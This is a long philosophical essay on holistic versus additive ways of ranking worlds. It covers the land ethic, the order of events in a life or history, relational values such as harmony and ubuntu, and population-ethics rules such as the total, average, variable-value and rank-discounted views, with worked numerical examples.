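Leopold pictured the land as a pyramid through which energy flows upward, from soil to plants to insects and on to the large carnivores, with fewer individuals in each successive layer. The land's structure consists of the characteristic numbers, kinds and functions of its species, and its health is its capacity to renew itself. In the American Southwest, livestock grazing caused poorer plants to replace good ones. The loss of plants caused erosion, which caused further loss of plants. Tourists found the result colourful and charming, so a pleasant view is a poor guide to the health of the land. Economic value is a poor guide too. Leopold doubted that people could sell, eat or otherwise make economic use of more than 5 per cent of Wisconsin's 22,000 native species of higher plants and animals, and he thought the others were entitled to continue anyway.

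Leopold's maxim is about right action and doesn't directly rank worlds as better or worse. J. Baird Callicott (1980), in *Animal Liberation*, drew out the theory of value behind it by treating the good of the biotic community as the ultimate measure of right and wrong. On this view, hunting deer may be a duty where there are too many, and predators such as the lynx deserve special protection even though they cause pain. Turning dairy cows out into a steep, shady wood may be kind to the cows but wrong, because they ruin the wood and the trout stream below it.

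Callicott contrasted this with Jeremy Bentham's claim that a community's interest is just the sum of its members' interests. Bentham had compared a community to a body, but Callicott argued that a person's interests are not the sum of their cells' interests, since exercise is good for the person but stresses many of the cells. However, nothing is good or bad for a cell in the way that pain is bad for a deer, so sacrificing cells for a body raises no question of fairness, which weakens the analogy.

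Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, called the land ethic "environmental fascism" in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) because it allows the sacrifice of individuals for the good of the whole. *Inherit the Wasteland* explains that if it is right to cull a species that threatens the ecological whole, consistency seems to require the same treatment for humans. William Aiken concluded that the land ethic would make it our duty to eliminate 90 per cent of the human population.

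In a later essay, *The land ethic*, Callicott agreed that a view with this implication would be monstrous, but denied that the land ethic has it. Leopold described each new stage of ethics as an "accretion", so duties to the land add to our duties to people rather than replacing them. Laura Westra similarly thinks that what is appropriate for ecosystems need not be appropriate in human ethics. Callicott offered two rules for conflicts. Duties to older and more intimate communities come before duties to newer and more impersonal ones, but a stronger interest can reverse that order. Under these rules, an old-growth forest with its spotted owls takes priority over loggers' jobs, because the loggers can find other work while the owls face extinction. But thousands of loggers' lives would take priority over millions of ancient trees.

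It isn't clear that the rules produce these humane verdicts. Callicott also applies the rules to Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man in occupied France who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Callicott concludes that the young man should join, because the destruction of France would be worse than his mother's despair. If a nation's survival counts as so strong an interest, we need to know how much human loss an ecosystem's survival could justify, and the rules don't specify this. The reply also doesn't help the deer, whose rights were Regan's main concern. Callicott says that killing other members of the biotic community is not wrong in itself, because the community depends on death as well as life.

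Another problem is deciding what to preserve. Doctors know whose health they are protecting, but ecologists can't say precisely whether the whole to keep in balance is a species, an ecosystem or the entire biosphere, as an article published by OpenMind notes. Ecologists have also largely given up the idea that undisturbed nature settles into a fixed balance. Callicott therefore revised Leopold's maxim, so that an action is right when it tends to disturb the biotic community only at normal scales of space and time. Extinction is natural, for example, but its present rate is far above normal. Ranking two worlds on the revised view would require knowing which species live in each, what they do there, and how the pace and extent of change compare with the past. Since the land ethic only supplements human ethics, all this would also have to be weighed against human welfare.

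### The order of events

Callicott's revised maxim depends on how fast things change, but not on whether they get better or worse. Direction does matter on the view that an improving life is better than a declining one with the same total welfare. David Velleman gives the classic defence of this view in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). He argues that if a life's value were the sum of its welfare over time, each happy year would raise the lowest value the life could end up with. But people reading a biography don't think, after the chapters on a happy childhood, that those years have already guaranteed the subject's life some minimum value.

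Velleman thinks the order of events in a life matters because later events change the meaning of earlier ones. A politician might struggle for years in obscurity and then either win high office or win the lottery and retire early. The politician may be equally well off at every moment in both cases, but the struggle turns out to be worthwhile only in the first. So on Velleman's view, even a complete record of someone's welfare at each moment, in order, does not determine how good the life is, because that also depends on how its events are connected. He adds that some bad turns in a life may be impossible to make up for with any amount of happiness at other times.

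Critics reply that the moments are not equal. According to Heathwood, some suspect that we prefer improving lives only because improvement has good effects. Richard Kraut, in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, holds that narrative should count only when it affects our experience. Velleman points out that his comparisons stipulate equal welfare, and that people who prefer the improving life defend their preference by appealing to the upward trend itself, not by denying the stipulation. But the stipulation is hard to keep in mind, since vindication is usually more pleasant than regret.

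The order of events in a civilisation's history may also matter. Suppose three generations of equal size live at average welfare 2, 5 and 8, while in another possible history the averages are 8, 5 and 2, and the same number of people live at each welfare level overall. The total view ranks the two histories equally, as does any other view on which only the number of people at each level matters. Many people would nevertheless prefer the rising history. On Velleman's reasoning, a rise that people achieved by abolishing slavery might also be better than one that followed a lucky discovery of oil, even if every welfare level were the same.

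Velleman's own theory does not straightforwardly extend to civilisations, though. He argues that a cow's life as a whole has no value for the cow. He assumes that a cow can't think of itself as lasting through time, so it can't care about the order of its good and bad moments, and he doubts that anything can be good in itself for a creature that can't care about it. A civilisation has no point of view apart from those of its members. They can care about its history, but if that makes a history of improvement better for them, the benefit is part of their welfare and is already included when welfare is added up.

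Alternatively, the shape of a history might be good without being good for anyone. Velleman allows for values of this general kind when he mentions the view that a just distribution of benefits is valuable even if it doesn't increase their total. The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) raises the question of why an order of events that gives a life more meaning should also increase the person's welfare. Someone who finds no answer might treat meaning as a separate value, which a civilisation's history could have even if the civilisation has no welfare of its own.

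But the strongest examples are less convincing when applied to a civilisation instead of a person. The people who went through the bad years of a marriage can enjoy the good years that follow, but enslaved people who died before abolition did not benefit from it. Saying that their suffering was redeemed because strangers later lived well seems callous in a way that it doesn't within one life. The analogy is closest when later generations finish what earlier ones began, as when a reformer's campaign succeeds after her death. Perhaps that success makes her life a better one. In that case the value of a life depends partly on what happens after it, but the value of the history could still be the sum of the values of its lives.

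### Harmony and ubuntu

Relationships between people are another candidate. In *The Ideal*, Moore argued that mutual affection between two admirable people is better than one-sided affection for someone who doesn't exist, partly because it involves two good people instead of one and partly because each is as the other believes them to be. Confucian and African traditions give relationships a much larger place than Moore did.

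Confucian texts distinguish *he*, usually translated as "harmony", from agreement. In the *Zuozhuan*, an ancient Chinese history that became a Confucian classic, the minister Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup in which the cook balances fish, vinegar, salt and plums. He tells his ruler that a courtier who always agrees with him is not in harmony with him, and compares such agreement to flavouring water with water, which nobody would want to eat. A good minister improves a plan the ruler likes by pointing out what is wrong with it. The *Analects* of Confucius likewise describe the exemplary person as seeking harmony and not sameness. Another classic, the *Zhongyong*, extends harmony beyond society, connecting it with the proper order of heaven and earth and the flourishing of all things.

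Ubuntu is a southern African term often explained by the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Archbishop Desmond Tutu, in *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999), called social harmony the greatest good. In *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007), Thaddeus Metz developed the idea into the principle that an action is right insofar as it produces harmony and reduces discord. For Metz, people are in harmony when they identify with each other, by thinking of themselves as "we" and pursuing shared projects, and show solidarity, by caring about each other's welfare and acting for each other's sake.

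One objection is that adding up welfare already counts friendship and community, because they make people's lives go better. Much of what the Confucian and ubuntu traditions praise could be part of a good life for the individual. The saying about persons may mean that someone becomes fully a person only through relationships, which is a claim about individuals and not about the value of worlds. Tutu's greatest good and Metz's first principle are easier to read as claims that harmony is valuable beyond what it adds to anyone's welfare.

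Critics also fear that harmony could become an excuse for silencing dissent or excluding outsiders. Yan Ying's soup analogy addresses the first worry in principle, since it implies that a group that suppresses disagreement has sameness rather than harmony. Solidarity partly addresses the second, because mistreating outsiders creates discord with them. But a principle of maximising harmony could still favour sacrificing one person to bring many others together. In later work, including *A Relational Moral Theory* (2022), Metz instead bases morality on respect for people's capacity for harmonious relationships. This protects the individual, but it makes the view less like an axiology, since it mainly concerns how to treat people rather than which worlds are better.

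Someone who does want to rank worlds by their relationships has to know who is connected to whom, and what they feel and do towards each other. One simple way to include this information is to add a term for each pair of people to the sum of their welfare:

V = Σ wᵢ + Σ rᵢⱼ,

where wᵢ is the welfare of person i and rᵢⱼ is the value of the relationship between i and j, counting each pair once. If a friendship is worth 3, two friends at welfare 8 make a world worth 19, and two strangers at the same level make one worth 16. The amount of information required grows quickly. Four people form 6 pairs, and a million people form about 500 billion. Yan Ying's soup would need a more complicated formula, because whether the salt goes well with the fish depends on how much vinegar and plum the cook has already added.

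## Which rules for combining welfare are non-separable, and what do they cost?

A holistic view doesn't have to use information about beauty, history or relationships. The average view and many other holistic rules use only a list of welfare levels. Most of these other rules are attempts to avoid a result that Derek Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

### The Repugnant Conclusion and the Mere Addition Paradox

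Let welfare 0 stand for a neutral life, which is as good for the person as a life with no experiences. Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is that for any population of people with excellent lives, some larger population would be better even though its members have lives barely worth living. The total view implies this because enough small amounts of welfare add up to more than any large amount. Ten people at welfare 100 have a total of 1,000, so on this view 1,001 people at welfare 1 make a better world.

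Giving up the total view does not by itself solve the problem. Suppose we add 2,000 people at welfare 0.5 to the ten at 100, without affecting the ten. According to the Mere Addition principle, as stated in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* (Spears and Stefánsson 2021), adding lives worth living without making anyone else worse off does not make a population worse. The 2,010 people have a total welfare of 2,000, so their average is just under 1. A world in which all 2,010 live at exactly 1 has more welfare and perfect equality, so it seems better. It follows that a population of 2,010 people at 1 is better than one of ten people at 100.

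Parfit called this the Mere Addition Paradox because steps that each look harmless lead to a conclusion that does not. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, prove a version that works for any starting numbers. A rule can avoid the conclusion only if it sometimes counts adding a good life as a loss, sometimes prefers inequality, or does not let "better than" carry over from one step to the next.

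Parfit's late answer to the Repugnant Conclusion was that every life worth living adds value that does not diminish, but that many excellent lives are still better than any number of mediocre ones. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, uses risk to argue against this. Let A be a world of many excellent lives, Z a larger world of mediocre ones, and Z+ a world like Z with ten times as many people. Having Z+ for certain seems better than a gamble with one chance in a trillion of yielding A and that otherwise yields Z. If so, A's advantage over Z is at most a finite multiple of Z+'s advantage over Z. If the value of extra lives never diminishes, adding enough mediocre lives to Z will produce a gain larger than that multiple, and the resulting world will be better than A. So anyone who counts every life worth living as a gain, and still rejects the Repugnant Conclusion, has reason to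 let extra lives count for less as their number grows. A life's contribution then depends on how many others there are, which violates separability.

### What separability leaves

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's theorem shows how few rules are separable. It concerns complete rankings, which compare every pair of populations, and it assumes that welfare levels are the only relevant information. It then imposes five conditions:

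- Anonymity: exchanging two people's welfare levels makes no difference.
- Strong Pareto: the Pareto principle holds for any two outcomes with the same people.
- Continuity: a very small change in welfare levels never makes a ranking jump.
- Existence independence: the ranking is separable.
- Weak existence of critical levels: for at least one population, there is some welfare level at which adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before.

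The only rules that satisfy all five are the critical-level generalized utilitarian ones:

V = Σ [g(wᵢ) − g(c)],

where wᵢ is the welfare of person i, g is a continuous function that rises with welfare, and c is a fixed critical level. This family includes the total view (for which c = 0), critical-level views and prioritarianism.

The proof starts with populations of the same size. Separability means that a trade-off between some people does not depend on how the others are faring. Together with Pareto and continuity, this implies that the ranking follows a sum with one term per person, and anonymity implies that every term uses the same function g. For populations of different sizes, suppose that adding a person at welfare level c to a population u leaves it exactly as good. By separability, we can add any other population v to both sides and then remove u from both, so adding a person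 at c to v also leaves it exactly as good. This makes c the critical level for every population. To compare two people with five, we can add three people at c to the two, which leaves their population exactly as good, and then compare the sums. This is equivalent to subtracting g(c) from each person's term in the original populations.

Leaving out the last condition allows some strange rules. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto 2022) describes a separable rule that always ranks the smaller population as better, whatever anyone's welfare, and ranks populations of equal size by their sum of transformed welfare. Sakamoto rightly calls this rule unacceptable.

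The surviving rules have problems too. They imply the Repugnant Conclusion if c is 0 and the Very Sadistic Conclusion if c is higher. The Very Sadistic Conclusion is that for any population of terrible lives, some population of lives worth living is worse. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, give an example with c = 30, where one person at −30 scores −60 and four people at 10 score −80. They accept this result to keep separability. They point out that their rule already treats each extra person below the critical level as a loss, so enough such losses will unsurprisingly outweigh a small number of bad lives. I doubt this will reassure anyone who thinks a life worth living can't be that sort of loss.

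### Five rules that give up separability

Average utilitarianism is simply the average view. Thomas Hurka's variable-value view (1983), which Yew-Kwang Ng examined in a simpler form in 1989, multiplies the average by a factor that depends on the number of people n:

V = average × s(n).

The factor s(n) rises with each added person, but by less each time, and never exceeds a fixed limit. The view therefore resembles the total view in small populations and the average view in large ones. Hurka's general version also transforms the average. The examples below use s(n) = 2(1 − ½ⁿ), which is 1 for one person, 1.5 for two and 1.75 for three, and always stays below 2.

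Theodore Sider (1991) described a rule he called geometrism, which lines people up from best off to worst off and gives each a smaller weight than the one before:

V = w₁ + k·w₂ + k²·w₃ + …, with k between 0 and 1.

It treats lives below 0 in a separate line that starts with the worst. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, propose rank-discounted utilitarianism, which starts from the other end. With w₁ now the welfare of the worst-off person, w₂ that of the next, and so on, its formula is

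V = Σ βʳ [u(wᵣ) − u(c)], with β between 0 and 1,

where r is a person's rank, u is a rising function and c is a critical-level parameter. The largest weight goes to whoever is worst off.

An egalitarian can instead subtract a penalty for inequality. Tarsney and Thomas discuss a rule of this kind:

V = n × (average − a·D).

Here D is the average welfare gap across all ordered pairs of people in the population, including each person paired with themselves, and a is a number between 0 and ½ that sets how much inequality matters.

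The table applies the rules to small populations, with k = β = ½ and a = ¼. For the rank-discounted rule, I set u(w) = w and c = 0 and divided the scores by β, which does not affect the ranking. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | Two people at 10 | The same two and one at 4 | A very large number at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 | 24 | no upper limit |
| Average | 10 | 8 | 1 |
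| Variable-value | 15 | 14 | below 2 |
| Sider's geometrism | 15 | 16 | below 2 |
| Rank-discounted | 15 | 11.5 | below 2 |
| Total minus inequality | 20 | 22 | no upper limit |

With these settings, the variable-value, geometric and rank-discounted rules agree whenever everyone has the same positive welfare, but treat inequality differently. None of the three is separable. Each scores two people at welfare 7 above one person at 10, with scores of 10.5 and 10. But adding a person at welfare 8 to both options reverses the ranking under each rule. The rank-discounted rule, for example, then gives 13 to the option with the person at 10 and 12.5 to the other.

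The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it implies that adding a good life can make the world worse merely because others are better off, and that adding a bad life can make it better. Blackorby and colleagues imagine two people at 6 and −14, whose average is −4. Adding someone at −2, whose life is not worth living, raises the average and so counts as an improvement. In Sakamoto's case, ten people start with good lives at 10. Adding a hundred people at 1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9. On the average view, adding the person with the bad life is therefore better. This is the Sadistic Conclusion, which compares additions to a population, whereas the Very Sadistic Conclusion compares whole populations.

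Variable-value views soften some of these results. In the table's example, a newcomer improves the world of two people at 10 if their welfare is above about 5.7, whereas the average view requires more than 10. But variable-value views can still count adding a bad life as an improvement. Two people at −10 score −15, and adding a third at −1 raises the score to −12.25. Hurka later suggested switching to the total whenever average welfare is not positive, which removes this problem. Blackorby and colleagues also object that somebody has to decide how large a population must be before extra people count for much less, and no number seems to have the required moral significance.

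Sider's rule, geometrism, accepts Mere Addition because adding a good life never lowers the score. This is why it ranks adding the newcomer at 4 as an improvement. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by ranking some unequal outcomes above equal ones. One person at 14 and another at 4 score 16, while two people at 10 score 15, even though the first pair has less total welfare and is less equal. Sider rejected the rule because of implications like this.

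Subtracting a penalty for inequality from total welfare does not prevent the Repugnant Conclusion, because a huge population whose members all live at 1 has no inequality to penalise. The rule can also violate Mere Addition. For example, adding someone at 1 to the two people at 10 lowers the score from 20 to 18. Subtracting the penalty from average welfare instead avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but brings back the average view's problems.

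### How much does rank-discounting avoid?

Rank-discounted utilitarianism performs best of the five rules. Asheim and Zuber prove that it avoids both the Repugnant and the Very Sadistic Conclusions and never counts adding a life below 0 as an improvement. This is because the weights β, β², β³ and so on have a finite sum, so people at any one welfare level can add only a limited amount, however many there are. Their axioms keep a limited form of independence. An unaffected person's existence makes no difference if that person is worst off in both options, or if that person is best off in both and the options contain the same number of people.

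The rule does violate Mere Addition, since a newcomer near the bottom moves everyone better off to a higher rank, where welfare counts for less. It also implies the Sadistic Conclusion for additions. With the table's settings, adding one person at −0.1 to two people at 10 gives a score of 7.4, but adding five people at 0.1 instead gives about 0.66. Asheim and Zuber's result doesn't conflict with this example because it is about whole populations.

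Choosing β is also awkward. As β approaches 0, the rule approaches absolute priority for the worst off, and as it approaches 1, it approaches an ordinary sum. Sakamoto objects in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2023, revised January 2025) that rank-discounting protects minorities too much and neglects the interests of the whole. For example, even at β = 0.99, all the people ranked 1,000th from the bottom or higher, however many there are, together have less than 1/200 of the worst-off person's weight. If nobody's rank changes, one unit of welfare for the worst-off person therefore matters more than 200 units for each of them.

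Setting β much closer to 1 avoids this in a population of moderate size, and Spears and Stefánsson calculate how close it must be for the world's population. They assume that adding a professor in a rich country, who is better off than 97.5 per cent of people alive, should not make the world worse. Adding the professor reduces the weight on the roughly 182 million people who are better off still. If those people are at most 1.0001 times as well off as the professor, β must exceed 0.99999995. But at that value, the rule ranks about 1.026 million people at welfare 0.01 above 100 people at welfare 100.

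They have a similar argument against variable-value views. Suppose ten trillion people will ever live. Suppose also that adding a person should not count as a loss if that person has at least a hundredth of the average welfare. Variable-value views then imply that ten trillion people at any positive level of welfare are better than ten billion people with lives nearly 100 times as good. A defender could reject the assumption about newcomers, but would then have to accept that adding a very good life can make the world worse.

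These rules therefore avoid the claim that *every* excellent population is worse than some mediocre one, but they still rank some excellent populations below mediocre ones. Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that any plausible ranking has some implication of this sort, so the Repugnant Conclusion can't help us choose between rankings. Their result relies on broader definitions of the conclusion, including one that compares additions to an existing population. Sakamoto replies that the broader version isn't necessarily counterintuitive. I think the example with 100 people is a more serious problem for rank-discounting, because it compares two whole populations, as Parfit did.

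### Avoiding both conclusions at once

Sakamoto's *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* constructs a rule that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and also the Sadistic Conclusion for additions, while satisfying anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and a mild preference for equality. It has two terms:

V = f(Σ g(wᵢ)) + G.

The function f keeps rising but never passes an upper limit. G is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare (the nth root of the product) if everyone's welfare is above 0, and 0 otherwise. A large population of lives barely worth living has a very small geometric mean, and because f is limited, the population's size cannot make up for it.

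Under this rule, adding one neutral person can make a huge population with high welfare score lower than one person alone. Suppose g(w) = w and f is the arctangent, whose limit is about 1.57. A trillion people at welfare 100 score about 101.57. Adding one neutral person reduces G to 0 and the score to about 1.57, which is less than the 3.11 that one person alone at welfare 2 would score. Sakamoto raises the same objection with the example of a "galactic utopia" that one neutral life could ruin.

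This fragility is hard to remove. Suppose that adding bad lives is never better than adding good ones. As the welfare of both groups of newcomers approaches 0, continuity implies that adding one neutral person and adding a million are equally good. So if improving other people's lives could make up for adding one neutral person, it could make up for adding a million. Equalising everyone's welfare would then lead back to the Repugnant Conclusion. A rule can avoid this by giving up continuity, but Sakamoto's example of such a rule lets one slightly bad life outweigh any gain to people who are already happy.

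Sakamoto also proves an impossibility result for stronger demands. Suppose a rule satisfies strong Pareto and continuity, never ranks equality below inequality with the same total, and has at least one critical level. Then it must either accept a version of the Repugnant Conclusion just above some critical level, or sometimes rank adding a worse group of people above adding a better one. The second option violates separability. So a holistic rule that meets these conditions still has bad implications.

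### Harsanyi's argument for adding, and Diamond's coin

The strongest case for adding up welfare comes from risk. John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem (1955) concerns a fixed group of people. He assumed that each person's good and the overall good both follow expected utility theory, on which the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. He also assumed a Pareto principle for gambles, under which two gambles are equally good overall if they are equally good for each person, and one is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for no one.

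By the Pareto principle, the value of a gamble can depend only on each person's expected utility. Since overall value is itself an expectation, this holds for every gamble only if overall value rises linearly with each person's utility. Overall value is therefore a weighted sum of individual utilities, and treating people impartially makes the weights equal.

Suppose Ann and Bob each have welfare 1 if they receive a medicine and 0 if they don't, and we choose between three options.

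| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected welfare, Ann | Expected welfare, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the only dose | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss for the only dose | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Toss for two doses or none | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 | ½ | ½ |

The expected total is 1 in every row, so someone who adds up welfare is indifferent between all three. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin for the only dose is better than giving it to Ann, because the toss gives Bob a fair chance. But however the coin lands, each of these two options leaves one person at 1 and the other at 0. If those outcomes are equally good, expected utility theory implies that the options are equally good. Diamond therefore rejected Harsanyi's use of that theory for the overall good.

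An egalitarian who cares about outcomes objects to Harsanyi for a different reason. Tossing a coin for the only dose always leaves Ann and Bob unequal, while tossing for two doses or none never does. The inequality-subtracting rule with a = ¼ gives the shared toss an expected score of 1 and the toss for one dose 0.75. Ann and Bob have the same prospects either way, so by ranking the shared toss higher, this egalitarian has to give up the Pareto principle for gambles. If each of the two doses raises welfare only to 0.9, the shared toss scores 0.9 and still ranks higher, although Ann and Bob would each have better prospects with the toss for one dose.

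This is a serious objection, because nobody could justify the choice to Ann or Bob by appealing to their own interests. The egalitarian can reply that people live with outcomes, not prospects, and that we know in advance that a toss for one dose will leave one person worse off than the other. Diamond's position has a different problem. Once the coin has landed heads, giving Ann the dose looks just like the first option, so if a toss was better before, it seems we should toss again. The natural reply is that Bob has already had his chance, but then the value of an outcome depends on how it came about. And if being denied a fair chance is bad for Bob, the table's figure for his welfare is wrong, and simply adding up the corrected figures might favour the toss.

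Even if we accept all of Harsanyi's premises, his theorem can't show that separability holds when the number of people varies. The average view satisfies the premises as well as the total view does, because dividing by the same number of people changes no ranking. The theorem also excludes some separable rules. For example, a prioritarian who values welfare w at √w will prefer a certain 0.49 for one person to an even chance of 1 or 0, although the gamble has higher expected welfare. Amartya Sen also questioned whether the utilities in the theorem, which represent how people rank gambles, measure welfare at all.

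Newer arguments are meant to go further. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) starts from a combination of assumptions that it describes as weak and derives a family of rules that includes maximising expected total welfare. Thomas reaches generalisations of the total view by asking what a self-interested person would choose without knowing who they were, but the result depends on how good or bad a chance of never existing would be for that person.

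### Levelling down

Suppose Ann's welfare is 10 and Bob's is 5, and a storm destroys enough of Ann's property to leave both at 5. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself seems committed to saying that the storm made the world better in one respect, though it helped nobody. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection in *Equality or Priority?* (1997).

A rule can value equality and still count the storm as a change for the worse. On the inequality-subtracting rule with a = ¼, the two people's combined score falls from 13.75 to 10, because the total falls by 5 while the penalty falls by only 1.25. As long as a is below ½, making someone worse off while helping nobody always lowers the score. Tarsney and Thomas add that rank-discounted rules avoid even the objection that levelling down is good in one respect, because they give every person's welfare a positive weight, so reducing anyone's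 is only a loss.

Critics also find the remaining claim absurd, because they think nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. But Danielsson's example of punishment challenges that principle. Anyone who thinks it is worse if Alf suffers for Beth's crime than for his own could still reject the value of equality, but not merely because equality benefits nobody.

### The same levels, different lives

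All these rules use only the number of people at each welfare level. Suppose a thousand people live at welfare 8 in each of two worlds, but their lives are all different in the first world and identical in every detail in the second. The numbers are the same for both worlds, so the total, average, variable-value, geometric, rank-discounted and egalitarian rules each rank the worlds equally. Changing the weights or the critical level can't separate them, because the rules' input doesn't include how the lives differ. The Saturation View (2026), which escapes the Mere Addition Paradox by letting near-duplicate experiences add less and less value, also requires information about what those experiences are like.

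## Can people our choices do not affect change which future is better?

Under a non-separable rule, the unaffected people who can change the ranking of futures can be anyone who ever lives, including people who died thousands of years ago.

Suppose a couple could have a child whose welfare would be 5. If everyone else who ever lives has an average welfare of 4.9, the child raises the average, so on the average view the birth makes the world better. But if excavations show that the ancient Egyptians were much happier than historians had thought, and that the true average is 5.1, then on the same view the birth makes the world worse, although it affects nobody in ancient Egypt. This is the Egyptology objection, which Jeff McMahan raised against the average view in 1981 and Parfit set in ancient Egypt in *Reasons and Persons*. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, calls the implication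 absurd, and thinks it equally obvious that causally isolated events in distant galaxies have no bearing on what we should do.

Distant galaxies also make the average view hard to apply, because the couple would need to know how many beings live there and how well they fare. Archaeologists can learn something about Egypt, but no signal from a sufficiently remote galaxy will ever reach us. Anyone who judges choices by their consequences has to act in ignorance, and a believer in the total view can't foresee the child's effects over the next thousand years either. But those unknowns are effects of the choice, and on a separable view such as the total view, nobody needs to know about anything the choice leaves unchanged.

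### Two ways to leave the Egyptians out

Kalle Grill proposed in 2023 that we average welfare within each generation and then add up the averages. On this view, the ancient Egyptians contribute a fixed amount to the sum, and nothing we learn about them affects the value of a birth today.

Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, reply that the same problem then arises within each generation. An ancient Mesoamerican woman deciding whether to have a child would still have to consider the Egyptians of her own time, across an ocean. Parents today would have to consider the fish born in the same year as their child. They might even do better to avoid having a child in a year when periodical cicadas hatch, since a happy child raises the average of a small generation by more. Also, according to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about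 which of two distant events came first, so they could disagree about who belongs to which generation, and therefore about which outcome is better.

Their most serious objection is that the sum of averages can rise when everyone is worse off. In their example, outcome B delays one person's birth and lowers everybody's welfare by 1.

| | Born in period 1 | Born in period 2 | Sum of the two averages |
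|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 21 and 31 (average 26) | 11 | 37 |
| Outcome B | 30 | 10 and 20 (average 15) | 45 |

The person at 21 lowered the first period's average, and even at 20 raises the second's. The "Okies" in the paper's title come from Will Rogers's joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. Even if nobody could have been born in a different period, so that the person at 20 in B is not the person at 21 in A, B is still worse for the other two and replaces the third with someone worse off. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that no view that sums the averages of separate groups is plausible, except possibly the two extremes: the average view, which puts everyone in one group, and the total view, which in effect puts each person in their own group.

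The other way out is to apply the average view only to the part of the world that our choices could in principle influence. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the idea that we have reason to make the world as a whole better. It can also set people with the same values against each other. Suppose Ada chooses between creating one person at welfare 0, who will die before Ben acts, and one person at −1, who will live after he acts. Ben then adds either three people at 5 or one at 6. If Ada creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that past life and adds the one person at 6. If Ada creates the person at −1, Ben counts that life and adds the three people at 5, because they bring the average to 3.5 instead of 2.5. Ada counts everyone, so she compares averages of 3 and 3.5 and creates the person at −1. Yet both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5 to this outcome,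 since that gives an average of 3.75 by Ada's count and 5 by Ben's.

### How much independence should we want?

Some violations of separability are much easier to accept. Tarsney and colleagues describe an egalitarian who objects to inequality only between people in some morally important relationship, such as trading with one another or belonging to the same political community. On this view, it might be wrong to create someone with a slightly good life if they would be much worse off than everyone around them. The ranking then depends on people the choice does not affect, but the child would live among them. Many readers will reject this verdict, but it isn't absurd in the way that having to consult Egyptologists is.

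Such relationships form chains, so they don't divide humanity into separate groups. You may trade with someone who trades with a third person you have no connection with. A rule that accounts for these relationships therefore has to be based on pairs of people rather than on averages within groups.

Complete independence from unaffected people is also too strong a requirement, at least where risk is involved. Wilkinson presents Jeffrey Russell's argument for this, which applies even to people who add up welfare. Suppose a series of coin tosses produces a number that is 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on without limit. One plan founds a settlement with that much total welfare if a separate coin lands heads, and another founds it if that separate coin lands tails. The plans are equally good. Now add a distant planet that neither plan affects, whose total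 welfare will be the same number if the separate coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails.

| World's total welfare | Probability ½ | Probability ¼ | Probability ⅛ | Probability 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the settlement on heads | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Found the settlement on tails | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The second plan is now better, since it offers the same chances except that 2 replaces 0, and only the unaffected planet has made the difference. Wilkinson thinks a more careful version of the Egyptology intuition survives this argument. But the intuition can't hold in every case, so a holistic view does not fail merely because it sometimes gives weight to unaffected people. It matters which people they are and how much they affect the choice.

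### Adding people to a large world

Tarsney and Thomas ask what non-separable views recommend when the number of unaffected people is very large. The average view is the simplest case. Suppose N people exist whatever we do, with average welfare b, and we can add n people with average welfare w. The average changes by

(Nb + nw)/(N + n) − b = n(w − b)/(N + n).

If N is far larger than the number of people we might add, N + n is almost the same for every option. The average view therefore favors the option with the largest n(w − b), which is how an additive view, the critical-level view with critical level b, would rank the additions.

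In the earlier choice between ten people at welfare 100 and 1,001 people at welfare 1, the average view favours the ten if nobody else exists. But if N other people live at welfare 0, the ten raise the average by 1,000/(N + 10) and the 1,001 raise it by 1,001/(N + 1,001). The second figure is larger when N exceeds 990,990, so the average view then favours the 1,001. Tarsney and Thomas prove a general formula for this threshold, which depends on the options being compared.

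This undermines one of the main attractions of the average view. The view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion when we compare whole populations, but implies something very similar when we compare additions to a large population with welfare 0. If the background people are well off, the average view instead has the problem of a positive critical level, which is that adding enough good lives with welfare below b is worse than adding one terrible life. The average view can face either problem, depending on who else exists, while an additive view with a fixed critical level faces only one of them.

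### Variable value, equality and rank

Variable-value views behave in the same way. Their factor for population size hardly changes once the population is enormous, so only the average matters. But there is no general threshold for how large the population must be, because the factor can rise almost linearly up to any size we choose.

Egalitarian rules become prioritarian. For the inequality-subtracting rule, with weight a and average welfare gap D, the contribution of a newcomer at welfare w to a very large population approaches

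f(w) = w − 2a·d(w) + a·D,

where d(w) is the average distance between w and the welfare levels of the background population. The 2 is there because D counts each gap once in each direction. Suppose half the background people live at 0 and half at 10, and a = ¼. Each extra unit of a newcomer's welfare is then worth 1.5 below 0, 1 between 0 and 10, and ½ above 10. The worse off the newcomer, the more a gain counts, as on a prioritarian view, but the weights come from how other people are faring. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for a wide class of rules that subtract a penalty for inequality.

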